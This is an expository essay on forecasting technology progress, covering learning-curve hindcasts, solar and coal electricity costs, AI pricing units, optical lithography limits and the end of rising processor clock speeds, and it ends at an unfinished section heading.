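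The technologies that improved fastest were also the least predictable. Transistors, memory chips and DNA sequencing had some of the largest yearly shocks in the data, while the price of milk fell slowly but very steadily, by about 2% a year. A forecaster who extends a steep trend should therefore expect large errors as well as rapid progress.

In these hindcasts, Wright's law used the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. Lafond and colleagues compared it with Moore's law, which uses only the date, on 51 of the same technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

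It is less clear how far these results apply to other technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, crude oil and power from combined-cycle gas turbines. They did this because they wanted to study improving technologies, but a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. Much of the data also came from published studies of learning curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve when costs have fallen. The hindcasts are good evidence that an existing trend tends to continue, but weaker evidence of how often a new technology will have one.

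### Solar forecasts against the record

In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond's method, which extends the past decline of about 10% a year, implies a price of about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual price that year at $0.26, or slightly less after correcting for inflation between the two sets of figures. This is very accurate for a ten-year forecast based only on past prices.

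The forecast for 2030 is still quite uncertain. Its central value is about $0.15 per watt, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8 in either direction. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, which looks much less likely now that prices have fallen over the past decade.

Forecasts of the cost of solar electricity have been less accurate. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that power from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They noted that power from large solar farms typically costs two thirds as much, which would be about 2.3 cents. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), power from new solar plants cost a global average of 4.4 cents in 2025. That is almost twice the central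 forecast but well within the wide error range that Nagy and colleagues gave, and inflation probably explains part of the gap.

Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Lafond and colleagues observed that academic and professional forecasters, including the International Energy Agency in 2014, generally expected the growth of solar power to slow, partly because sunshine is intermittent and energy is hard to store. IRENA reports that builders added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025 alone, and Baumgärtner and Farmer find no significant departure from exponential growth so far. Storage was a bottleneck, but its cost fell too. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that large batteries cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, some 95% less than in 2010.

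The models of the economy and climate that governments use to plan for global warming were also too pessimistic about solar power. Of about 570 scenarios from 13 such models, 85% had higher solar costs than Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast. Some scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than already exists. Many started from outdated prices, and most of the disagreement disappeared when Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected them. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, reports that both experts and statistical models predicted slower cost declines than occurred for six energy technologies, although the experts had far more information.

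### Why cheaper modules did not mean cheaper power

The price of solar electricity has barely moved since 2023. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) shows that the cost of building a solar plant fell by more than 10% in 2024, while the price of solar electricity rose by 0.6%. That price stayed level in 2025. Someone looking only at the price might conclude that solar power had reached a limit.

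The cost of solar electricity depends on three main quantities:

cost per megawatt-hour = (building cost × yearly charge) ÷ yearly output

The yearly charge is the percentage of the building cost that the owner must pay each year to investors and for upkeep. Suppose a plant costs $700 per kilowatt of capacity, the charge is 9%, and each kilowatt produces 1.4 megawatt-hours a year. The owner pays $63 a year per kilowatt, so the electricity costs $63 ÷ 1.4, or $45 per megawatt-hour. If the building cost falls by 10% to $630 while higher interest rates raise the charge to 10%, the owner still pays $63 and the electricity still costs $45. This is roughly what happened in 2024, when the cost of electricity rose slightly. IRENA attributed the rise to financing costs, how much new plants could produce, and changes in which countries were building.

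Modules also make up a smaller share of the total cost than they once did. At $260 per kilowatt, they account for under 40% of the building cost in this example, so most of that cost would remain even if modules were free. The rest, which engineers call the *balance of system*, includes frames, wiring, permits and labour. These costs had fallen by 12% a year, about as fast as module prices. If they stopped falling, the total would soon stop falling too.

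Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but Baumgärtner and Farmer find no decline in the other costs of building a wind farm over almost three decades. They suggest that bigger turbines produce cheaper power but are harder to install, and that the added difficulty cancels out what builders learn. If both trends continue, the cost of wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour.

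That floor is an extrapolation, not a physical limit. IRENA's average for new onshore wind in 2025 was already lower, at $33. The two figures are not directly comparable, because China built about three quarters of the new capacity and so counts heavily in IRENA's weighted average, while costs in many other countries are much higher. Still, the lower figure suggests that the installation costs behind the floor depend a good deal on where and how companies build.

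Two flat years are weak evidence that solar power has stopped getting cheaper. A two-year pause is not unusual in a series that falls by 10% a year on average, with typical shocks of 15%. Module prices also rose in the mid-2000s, when silicon was expensive, before resuming their fall. But IRENA expects smaller declines up to 2035 than in the past, and solar capacity can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036 if that growth continued.

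Wright's and Moore's laws will give different forecasts when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast solar power at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 using Moore's law, and at $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible assumptions about how many plants the world will build.

### Coal and the limits of steam

Coal-fired electricity once got cheaper much as solar power does now. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006. Adjusted for inflation, the cost fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose by 57% between 1970 and 2006.

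More than half of the long fall came from *thermal efficiency*, the share of the energy in coal that a plant turns into electricity. The first plants converted less than 3%. By about 1960 the average was above 30%, so a plant needed less than a tenth as much coal to produce the same amount of electricity. The average then stayed between 32% and 34% for the next half century.

A fundamental limit lies behind this plateau, but some distance away. An engine that runs on heat cannot turn all of it into work, because it has to release some at a lower temperature. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the principle in 1824, and in modern terms the highest possible efficiency is

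1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

with both temperatures measured in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. American plants settled on steam at about 1,000 °F, or 811 kelvins. If the surroundings are at 300 kelvins, about 27 °C, Carnot's limit is 1 − 300/811, or 63%.

No steam plant reaches 63% efficiency, because the water in the boiler absorbs much of its heat while still far below the peak temperature. McNerney and colleagues put the theoretical limit for the kind of steam cycle in common use at about 46%. Heat escaping up the chimney, friction in the turbine and power for the plant's own pumps reduce the output to about 70% of that, or 32%, which is almost exactly what American plants achieved.

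Engineers could have raised the limit by making the steam hotter, but each increase in temperature helped less than the last. Heating the steam to 1,000 °F instead of 500 °F raises Carnot's limit from 44% to 63%. Another 500 degrees would raise it only to 72%, and the plant would need expensive metals to withstand the heat and pressure. Coal was cheap, so the fuel saved was rarely worth the cost. The best individual plants had reached 40% in the 1960s, and average efficiency in Europe and Japan kept rising while the American average stayed flat. McNerney and colleagues therefore interpret the American plateau as the point where a better plant would have cost more than it saved.

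*Combined-cycle* plants bypassed the limits of steam. They burn natural gas and send the hot gases straight through a turbine, at temperatures that can exceed 1,500 °C. At 1,500 °C, Carnot's limit is 83%. The exhaust is still hot enough to boil water for a second turbine that runs on steam. If the gas turbine converts 40% of the fuel's energy and the steam turbine converts 35% of what is left, the plant's total efficiency is 40 + 0.35 × 60, or 61%. The best modern plants are slightly more efficient than this, at almost twice the American coal average.

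Carnot's formula applies to both kinds of plant. The 46% ceiling was a design limit for one steam cycle at one temperature, so an engineer in 1965 who took it as the limit for all power stations would have been very wrong. But the engineer could have correctly ruled out a second tenfold gain in efficiency, because the average was already 33% and no heat engine can exceed 100%.

### A floor made of fuel

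Efficiency gains had also masked the effect of coal prices, which have fluctuated for more than a century without a lasting trend. McNerney and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend to speculation. If coal were clearly going to become much more expensive, speculators would buy and store it now, which would raise today's price. Knowledge of how to build power stations, by contrast, can accumulate for decades and reduce costs predictably.

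Once efficiency stopped improving, the price of coal set a floor under the price of electricity. Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents, 5 for fuel and 5 for the plant, and only the plant's cost falls, by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. The first doubling reduces the total by 10%, to 9 cents. After nine doublings the total is 5.67 cents, and the tenth reduces it by only 2.4%, to 5.54. The plant's cost is still falling at the same rate per doubling, but the total has almost stopped falling. A Wright's law forecast based on the first few doublings would have missed this slowdown, while forecasting fuel and plant costs separately would have predicted it from the start.

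The floor also moves with the price of coal. Between 1968 and 1978, higher coal prices alone raised the cost of coal power by 64%. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would have cut fuel costs by 23%, far less than the tenfold saving of earlier decades.

Combined-cycle plants exceeded the efficiency limit of steam plants, but their power still can't cost less than the fuel they burn. In 2025, power from new gas plants cost nearly $100 per megawatt-hour in countries with expensive gas, such as Italy, Germany and Japan, according to North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*. Solar power has no fuel cost, which is the main reason to expect its costs to keep falling for longer than coal's did.

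### When experience comes with rising costs

The plants also became more expensive to build. The construction cost of a coal plant per kilowatt of capacity fell by a factor of more than five between 1902 and 1970, then doubled by 1987, while American companies kept building plants and gaining experience.

New laws required much cleaner plants. One study that McNerney and colleagues cite found that equipment to remove sulphur added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Together these account for less than a quarter of the doubling. Longer construction times, high interest rates and falling productivity in the building industry also contributed, but nobody has fully explained the rise.

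Nuclear power is a more extreme case. Farmer and Lafond show that its cost in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three after the first commercial plant opened in the 1950s. For several decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond note that the costs of coal and nuclear power are hard to compare over time, partly because plants became cleaner and safer. A reactor that met later safety rules was in effect a different product from one built in the 1960s, although both produced electricity.

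Henry Ford's Model T shows the same problem in a simpler form. Its price followed Wright's law closely for about twenty years, while Ford kept making essentially the same car. When the company replaced it with better models, the price went up. McNerney and colleagues conclude that an extrapolation may hold only while the requirements for a product stay fixed. So before extending a cost curve, a forecaster should ask whether customers or regulators are likely to demand something different.

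### Does production cause costs to fall?

A curve that forecasts costs well may still not show that producing more lowers them. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs can also cause production to rise. Some costs would have fallen anyway, because of better materials, better computers or ideas from other industries.

A simple model by the economist William Nordhaus shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose costs fall by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to experience, and experience has only a weak effect, with b equal to 0.1, a true learning rate of about 7%. Demand grows by 10% a year on its own, and every 1% fall in price raises sales by another 1%. In the long run, costs then fall by 6.7% a year and cumulative production grows by 16.7%. Plotting one against the other gives a b of 6.7 ÷ 16.7, or 0.4, which implies a learning rate of 24%. Forecasts based on that rate would be fine as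 long as these trends continued, but a government that used it to justify subsidising production would see costs fall much less than it expected.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, chose to study the Second World War because demand then did not depend on price. American forces ordered the weapons they needed for battle. Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not simply rise in step with time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, started in May 1943, reached about 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work needed for each car continued to fall.

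The study used 152 monthly records of labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle, early and late costs for 523 military products, and ten indices of contract prices for the War Department as a whole and its branches. Across these data, growing experience and the passage of time each explained roughly half of the average fall in costs. A revised version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reached the same conclusion.

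This is the best available evidence that extra production reduces costs, and that learning curves tend to exaggerate the effect. But "experience" here includes everything that grew along with production, such as new machinery and research. An earlier study of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the war, found that most of the apparent learning came from additional equipment. Another, of the Boeing plant that made B-17 bombers, found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled down, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car. The effect of experience also varied widely between products, so the average of one half is a poor estimate for any particular product.

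### Chips, tokens and the problem of units

Computer hardware has some of the steepest cost curves on record. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over nearly four decades, and the cost of computer memory by about 36%. Before extending such curves to AI, a forecaster has to decide what the product is.

Farmer and Lafond say that finding a constant unit is a problem throughout technology forecasting. A kilowatt-hour is a good unit because customers can use one from 2025 the same way as one from 1925. Counting AI chips works poorly because each generation does more work and often costs more. Cost per arithmetic operation is a better measure, but operations differ in precision, and a chip completes fewer useful operations when it has to wait for data.

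The usual price for running a model, dollars per million tokens, has the same weakness. Suppose a developer halves the price of a token, but its new model writes ten times as many tokens while working through a problem. Each answer now costs five times as much. But if the old model couldn't solve the problem, a correct answer that was unavailable at any price is now affordable. A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by fixing the task and the required quality, then tracking the lowest price of achieving them. That curve leaves out the newest abilities, which have no earlier price to compare with.

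Some prices have also fallen too fast for learning through production to be a natural explanation. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it had reduced the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December, and credited improvements throughout its system. At a learning rate of 20%, a fall of that size requires cumulative production to double just over ten times, which here would mean growing more than a thousandfold in about three months.

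It is unclear what would count as cumulative production for AI. It could be the number of chips made, the operations they have performed, the tokens models have generated or the number of models trained. Developers also learn from their competitors' published research, so one company's experience may reduce another's costs.

As long as everything grows exponentially, counting computing power or counting chips gives the same forecast. Suppose the price of a fixed task halves every year while the total computing power used so far grows 4.5-fold and the total number of chips made doubles. Counting computing power gives a learning rate of 27%, and counting chips gives one of 50%. Both fit the past perfectly, so even ten years of such smooth data would not show which one to believe. If computing power then keeps growing as before, because each chip is better, but the total number of chips grows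 by only 40% in the next year, the first curve predicts that the price will halve again, and the second predicts a fall of 29%.

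## Optical lithography: predicted ends that did not come

Transistors became much cheaper mainly because chipmakers kept making them smaller. Chipmakers print circuits with light, a process called *optical lithography*. From 1977 onwards, experts repeatedly predicted that light would soon be too coarse to print smaller circuits. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reconstructs the first of these forecasts and explains why it was wrong.

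To print a pattern, a chipmaker coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called a *resist*. A machine shines light through a *mask*, a template of the circuit, and projects the image onto the resist. Chemicals then remove the exposed resist, and the pattern that remains guides the next step, such as depositing metal. In the early 1990s a chip could need twenty rounds of this, each lined up precisely with the one before.

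Light spreads out as it passes through the fine gaps in a mask, which blurs the image. Rayleigh's formula gives the smallest feature a machine can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

A smaller resolution means finer detail. The *numerical aperture* measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and a wider cone captures more detail. The factor k1 covers most other influences, including the resist, the mask and how well the factory controls the process.

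### The limit of 1.44 microns

The machines of the late 1970s used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres and had an aperture of about 0.167. Experts took k1 to be 1.0, so the finest feature was 436 ÷ 0.167, or about 2,600 nanometres (2.6 microns). They thought light below about 240 nanometres would be too difficult to use, which put the limit at 240 ÷ 0.167, or 1.44 microns. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", a name the industry gives to 365 nanometres.) Experts expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over before 1990.

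A larger aperture seemed to be ruled out by the *depth of focus*, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

Doubling the aperture halves the resolution but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Chipmakers in the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, because wafers are never perfectly flat. With k1 at 1.0, dividing the second formula by the first gives a ratio of 0.5 ÷ aperture, which equals three when the aperture is 0.167. The forecast therefore looked secure for two reasons, since the best machines had an aperture of 0.167 and chipmakers apparently could not have used a larger one.

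### How the constants moved

The forecast was based on machines that used curved mirrors to scan the image across the wafer, and enlarging the aperture of such mirrors was very hard. In 1978 manufacturers introduced *steppers*, which project the image through glass lenses onto one small part of the wafer at a time. These lenses could be made larger, and Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, soon improved them far beyond what experts had thought possible.

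The new lenses would have been of little use if chipmakers had still needed the old depth of focus. As the depth of focus shrank, they managed it more carefully and learned to work with one about equal to the resolution. At 240 nanometres, this meant keeping the wafer's surface in focus to within about half a micron instead of more than four. Better resists and tighter process control also reduced k1.

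Recalculating the limit after each change, with the wavelength still at 240 nanometres, gives:

| Assumption | k1 | Aperture | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 microns |
| Larger glass lenses | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.56 microns |
| Depth of focus equal to resolution | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 microns |
| Better resists and control, in production | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 microns |
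| The same, in research laboratories | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 microns |

The calculated limit fell sixfold with no change in wavelength. A larger aperture contributed a factor of three and a smaller k1 a factor of two, and the forecasters had treated both numbers as fixed.

### Why the forecast was convincing

Many managers and scholars at the time believed that a technology has a *life cycle* in which it improves slowly at first, then quickly once the industry settles on a standard design, and then slowly again as the design nears its limits. Performance plotted against effort would form an S-shaped curve. Some writers concluded that they could predict the top of the curve from physical limits, such as the limit that wind sets on a sailing ship's speed.

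Henderson (1997), in *On the dynamics of forecasting in technologically complex environments*, accepts the technology life cycle as a description of the past but warns that using it uncritically in forecasting can be dangerous. Her own plots of feature size against research effort look like the life-cycle curve, which is partly why she distrusts the theory. If X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have explained the change with Rayleigh's formula, and the forecast that optical lithography would end would have looked like sound physics.

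Henderson collected the costs, sales and technical history of every commercial project to develop a lithography machine between 1962 and 1986. She also interviewed more than a hundred people, mostly engineers and executives, and asked them to correct her account. She concludes that years of refining one design had led experts to take its lenses, resists and customers for granted, with "levels of current performance being mistaken for absolute limits". Her records are strong evidence of which numbers changed, but weaker evidence of what the forecasters had been thinking, because she held the interviews about ten years after the first forecasts.

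The belief that optical lithography had a limit affected companies' investments. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by the early 1990s a replacement for optical machines had to print features of 0.1 microns.

*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (Christensen, 1992) argues that an established technology may stop improving because companies expect it to and invest elsewhere. This did not happen in lithography, where some companies kept working on the old machines. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) reports that when Nikon moved to 365-nanometre light in 1985, Canon chose to build larger lenses for 436-nanometre light.

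### Gordon Moore's forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year since 1959. In what became the first version of Moore's law, he predicted that the doubling would continue for another ten years, to about 64,000 components, and the industry roughly kept to that pace.

Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, describes how he revised his law in 1975. He divided past growth in the number of components per chip into larger chips, finer features and "cleverness", which mostly meant packing components more tightly. Cleverness had contributed about half of the growth, but the newest memory chips had no wasted space left. Moore therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years.

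The calculation implied that growth would slow immediately, but Moore added five years to his forecast because he knew that Intel was about to launch some unusually dense memory chips. Particles from the packaging corrupted the data in such chips, Intel never sold them, and growth slowed at once, as calculated. The calculation correctly forecast a limit, since wasted space cannot fall below zero. The lithography forecast treated k1 as fixed at 1.0 and the aperture as fixed at 0.167, though nothing in physics required either value.

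By 1995 Moore could not see "any way that conventional optics carries us any further" than 0.18 microns. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but he thought this time was different because almost every material absorbs the shorter wavelengths that finer features seemed to require. Henderson reported in 1994 that other experts also expected optical lithography to reach its limit, at about 0.20 microns, and lose its place in the most advanced factories within three or four years.

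Chipmakers used machines with 248-nanometre light to make features smaller than 180 nanometres. Adner and Kapoor report that the industry's roadmap lowered its predicted limit for these machines from 250 nanometres in the 1991 edition to 150 in 1997 and 130 in 1999. The machines reached 130 nanometres in 2001. The next generation, which used 193-nanometre light, was late because its resists were not ready, so companies moved research money back to the older machines.

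Moore was right that materials would cause trouble. The industry tried to move to light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres, which required very pure calcium fluoride lenses and new mask materials, but the machines were never widely adopted. However, he wrongly assumed that finer features required shorter wavelengths.

### Water, repeated exposures and mirrors

In air, no lens can have a numerical aperture above 1. In 2005 manufacturers began selling immersion machines, which fill the gap between lens and wafer with water. Water bends light more than air does, which eventually allowed an aperture of 1.35. The wavelength stayed at 193 nanometres, so chipmakers could keep their masks and resists with minor changes.

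Meanwhile, Goossens reports in *The amazing longevity of Moore's Law* that k1 fell below 0.30 for the most demanding layers. At 0.30, an immersion machine can print features of 0.30 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 43 nanometres. These are about 60 times finer than the 2.6-micron features of the late 1970s, and the shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of only 2.3.

Unlike the earlier assumptions, k1 has a fundamental limit. A mask of closely spaced lines splits light into several beams, and the lens must catch at least two of them to form an image of the lines. Below a k1 of 0.25 it can catch only one, which limits immersion machines to 36 nanometres.

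Chipmakers got around this limit with *multiple patterning*, in which they print one set of lines and then another in the gaps. Rayleigh's formula still limits each exposure, but the combined pattern is finer than any single exposure could make. By 2010 this method was producing 22-nanometre features with 193-nanometre light, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*. Every extra exposure adds cost, time and another chance of defects.

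*Extreme ultraviolet* (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used in immersion lithography. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The first production machines had a numerical aperture of 0.33, compared with 1.35 for immersion machines, so their resolution at the same k1 was only about 3.5 times finer.

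The idea was unpopular at first. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) recounts that when researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a related system in 1986, US government reviewers replied that features of 0.1 microns "would never be needed". Supporters of EUV badly underestimated its lead time. Jos Benschop, who started the EUV programme at the Dutch machine maker ASML in 1997, once predicted volume production in 2006, but the first commercial product arrived in 2019.

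Much of the delay in EUV lithography came from the light source, which fires a laser twice at each of 50,000 tin droplets a second, turning them into plasma that emits EUV light. Hofman (2022) explains in *Making EUV* that ASML needed 250 watts of this light to process 125 wafers an hour. Early machines could print the patterns, but too slowly to be economical for chipmakers.

### What the forecasters got right

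The forecasters look less mistaken if "optical lithography" is treated as several technologies. Adner and Kapoor used technical specifications, sales data and interviews with 32 experts to study ten generations of machines introduced between 1972 and 2009, eight of which they count as optical. The mirror-based scanners of the 1970s never got far beyond a numerical aperture of 0.167, and steppers overtook them in annual sales within five years, so the forecasters had correctly identified a limit of that design.

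Adner and Kapoor attribute much of X-ray lithography's failure to its own masks and resists, whereas Henderson emphasises how far optical machines improved. VerWey's account supports Adner and Kapoor's explanation, since IBM and the Japanese company NTT both gave up on X-ray lithography after deciding that they could not solve the problems with its masks. Even if optical lithography had stopped improving at 1.44 microns, X-ray lithography might not have been ready to replace it.

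Across the ten cases, new machines took over in two to five years when the old ones had little room to improve and the new ones could use existing masks and resists. When neither was true, the new machines took eleven years or never took over. The pattern is useful but comes from a single industry. Adner and Kapoor also measured each old technology's room for improvement by how much it later improved, which a forecaster could not have known.

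The X-ray forecast arguably came true with EUV, but about thirty years later than expected and using mirrors that the first X-ray machines did not have. Researchers called EUV "soft X-ray" lithography until 1993, when they renamed it, partly to avoid the association with a method that had failed. A chipmaker that believed the forecast in the 1980s would have waited for X-ray machines when it should have been buying steppers.

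But this reading is right about the expense. To keep using light, chipmakers had to replace their machines repeatedly, and suppliers had to develop new lasers, lenses and resists. Moore recalled that a lithography machine cost about $12,000 in 1968. The newest EUV model costs about $380 million, roughly 30,000 times as much before adjusting for inflation.

### Cost and the remaining headroom

In 1995 Moore thought money would control the pace of progress. Martin van den Brink, later ASML's chief technology officer, predicted in 2007 that economics, not physics, would end the shrinking of chips, according to Bits&Chips' *The end of the roadmap*.

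ASML's newest machines, called High NA, are a test of that prediction. They raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 and can print features of about 8 nanometres (Tom's Hardware, *ASML explores Hyper-NA chipmaking tools as the next step in shrinking transistors*). But their optics halve the area one exposure can cover, from 858 to 429 square millimetres, so the largest chips need two exposures joined together. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, cites an estimate that a High NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as one on an older EUV machine. At that ratio, High NA saves money only when one exposure replaces at least three on the older machine.

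In July 2026 Intel began selling laptop processors with some layers printed on High NA machines (ASML, *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). This shows that the machines work in mass production, but not that they save money, because Intel can print the same layers on older machines. By September four customers were running ten machines between them, and Huang argues that adoption now depends more on cost than on optics (*High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, 2026). TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, plans to use High NA in volume from 2030, according to ASML (2026). TSMC and ASML also want to introduce larger masks by 2033, which would remove the need to join exposures.

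ASML has not decided whether to build a successor with a numerical aperture of about 0.75. Van den Brink doubted in 2022 that it would, as van Gerven reported in *Hyper-NA after high-NA?*. In *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics*, van Gerven (2025) reports that the chief executive has since said the company will build the machine when customers need it and the business case makes sense.

Rayleigh's formula also leaves less room for improvement than it did in the 1970s. With 240-nanometre light, a k1 of 0.25 and an aperture of 1, the limit for a single exposure in air would have been 60 nanometres. The forecasters could have calculated at the time that this was 24 times smaller than their 1.44 microns. The same calculation for EUV light in a vacuum gives 3.4 nanometres, which is about 2.4 times smaller than High NA can print. Multiple patterning can go further, but chipmakers have to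 pay for every additional exposure.

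## Processor clock speeds: a ceiling that did arrive

Chipmakers kept making transistors smaller, but around 2005 this stopped making processors much faster. A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its *clock speed* is the number of steps per second. Desktop processors reached 3 to 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s, and the fastest now reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. The industry had planned for almost 29 gigahertz by 2016.

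### Why smaller used to mean faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and colleagues worked out what happens when a chipmaker shrinks a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. The result, now called *Dennard scaling*, was a set of "very convenient scaling properties", in the words of the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012). The power a transistor uses in switching is

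power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

where capacitance is the charge the transistor needs per volt. Suppose every dimension and the voltage are halved. The capacitance halves too, so each switch needs only a quarter of the charge. The current that delivers this charge halves, so a switch takes half as long and the clock can run twice as fast. The power per transistor is then ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter of what it was. Four of the new transistors fit in the space of an old one, so each square millimetre gives off the same heat as before while doing eight times as much switching.

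This only works if the voltage keeps falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a *threshold voltage*. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross. At room temperature, this leakage falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage is below the threshold, however small the transistor is. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 0.4 volts to 0.2 would multiply the leakage by about 2,000.

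The supply voltage has to stay well above the transistors' threshold voltage to drive a strong current. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and another 0.3 to deliver enough current. Chips today use about 0.7 volts. If the transistors' dimensions halve while the voltage stays the same, the heat from each square millimetre doubles at the old clock speed and quadruples if the clock speed also doubles.

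In a 1974 paper, Dennard and colleagues had already warned that a transistor's behaviour below its threshold voltage "does not scale as desired". Supply voltages were then many times higher than today's, so chipmakers could lower them for decades before this behaviour became a problem.

Engineers later brought leakage under control. Ho and colleagues recount that it grew from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micron features to about 10% at 0.1 microns, and that the industry projected in the early 2000s that it would become the main use of power within the decade. Instead, a 2014 study put it below 2% of a processor's energy. In the 2010s chipmakers adopted *FinFETs*, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current much better. But the 60-millivolt rule applies to FinFETs too, so they did not restore Dennard scaling.

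### The roadmap's record

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set out what chipmakers would need over the next 15 years, and 839 experts contributed to the 2001 edition. Its forecasts of clock speed fell in stages:

| Edition | Forecast long-run growth in clock speed | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2000 | Doubling each generation, about 40% a year | |
| 2001 to 2005 | About 17% a year | Each clock step was already about as short as was useful |
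| 2007 | About 8% a year | Limit on the power of a chip |
| 2011 | About 4% a year | Leakage held back faster transistors |

The first revision was good forecasting. Faster transistors had contributed only a factor of about 1.4 to each doubling of clock speed. The other factor of 1.4 came from splitting the work into shorter steps, each with fewer transistors switching in sequence. Kahng (2013), in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, recalls that by 2001 designers were close to a basic limit of about 12 gate delays per step. The roadmap group therefore removed this source of growth from the forecast, much as Moore had done with the gains from eliminating wasted space on memory chips.

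The remaining 17% still depended on Dennard scaling. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) projected that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007 and 28.8 in 2016, while the supply voltage fell from 1.1 volts to 0.4. At the 0.7 volts that chips actually use, each switch takes about three times as much energy as at 0.4.

The group knew that heat was a problem, and warned in the same edition that processors designed in the existing way would exceed the power limits of their packaging more than 25-fold by 2016. Yet the 2005 edition still forecast that clock speeds would grow by 17% a year until 2022. The roadmap did not list power dissipation as a reason for slower clock growth until 2007, when the group accepted a limit of 130 watts per chip. Until then, the experts had apparently treated heat as a problem for designers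 to solve and left it out of the clock forecast.

At a conference in February 2001, Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade if designs continued on their current path, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). In his accompanying paper, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), he named "fundamental power limitations" as a constraint on the industry's approach. One remedy he suggested, which the industry later adopted, was to put several processors on one chip.

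Defenders of the roadmap usually say that its figures were targets. Allan and colleagues describe it as written "in the spirit of a challenge", and it marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Kahng's account supports this defence. Clock speeds were visibly flattening by 2007, but the roadmap group felt that forecasting zero growth would stall innovation that other products needed. To fit 8% growth within the power limit, they added what Kahng calls a "magic" 5% yearly cut in how often transistors switch.

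Sebastian Nickel researched whether the industry had foreseen the end of rising clock speeds. He asked several insiders whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure to predict or merely the end of ambitious targets. Dennard replied that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

Dennard's answer makes sense for a chipmaker, which would rather waste some research money preparing for a 10-gigahertz processor that never comes than risk losing its market by giving up too early. A plan can be reasonable even if its target is unlikely to be met. But anyone who reads such a plan as a forecast will expect too much, and the error will be largest where the planners knew of no solution.

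### More processors instead of faster ones

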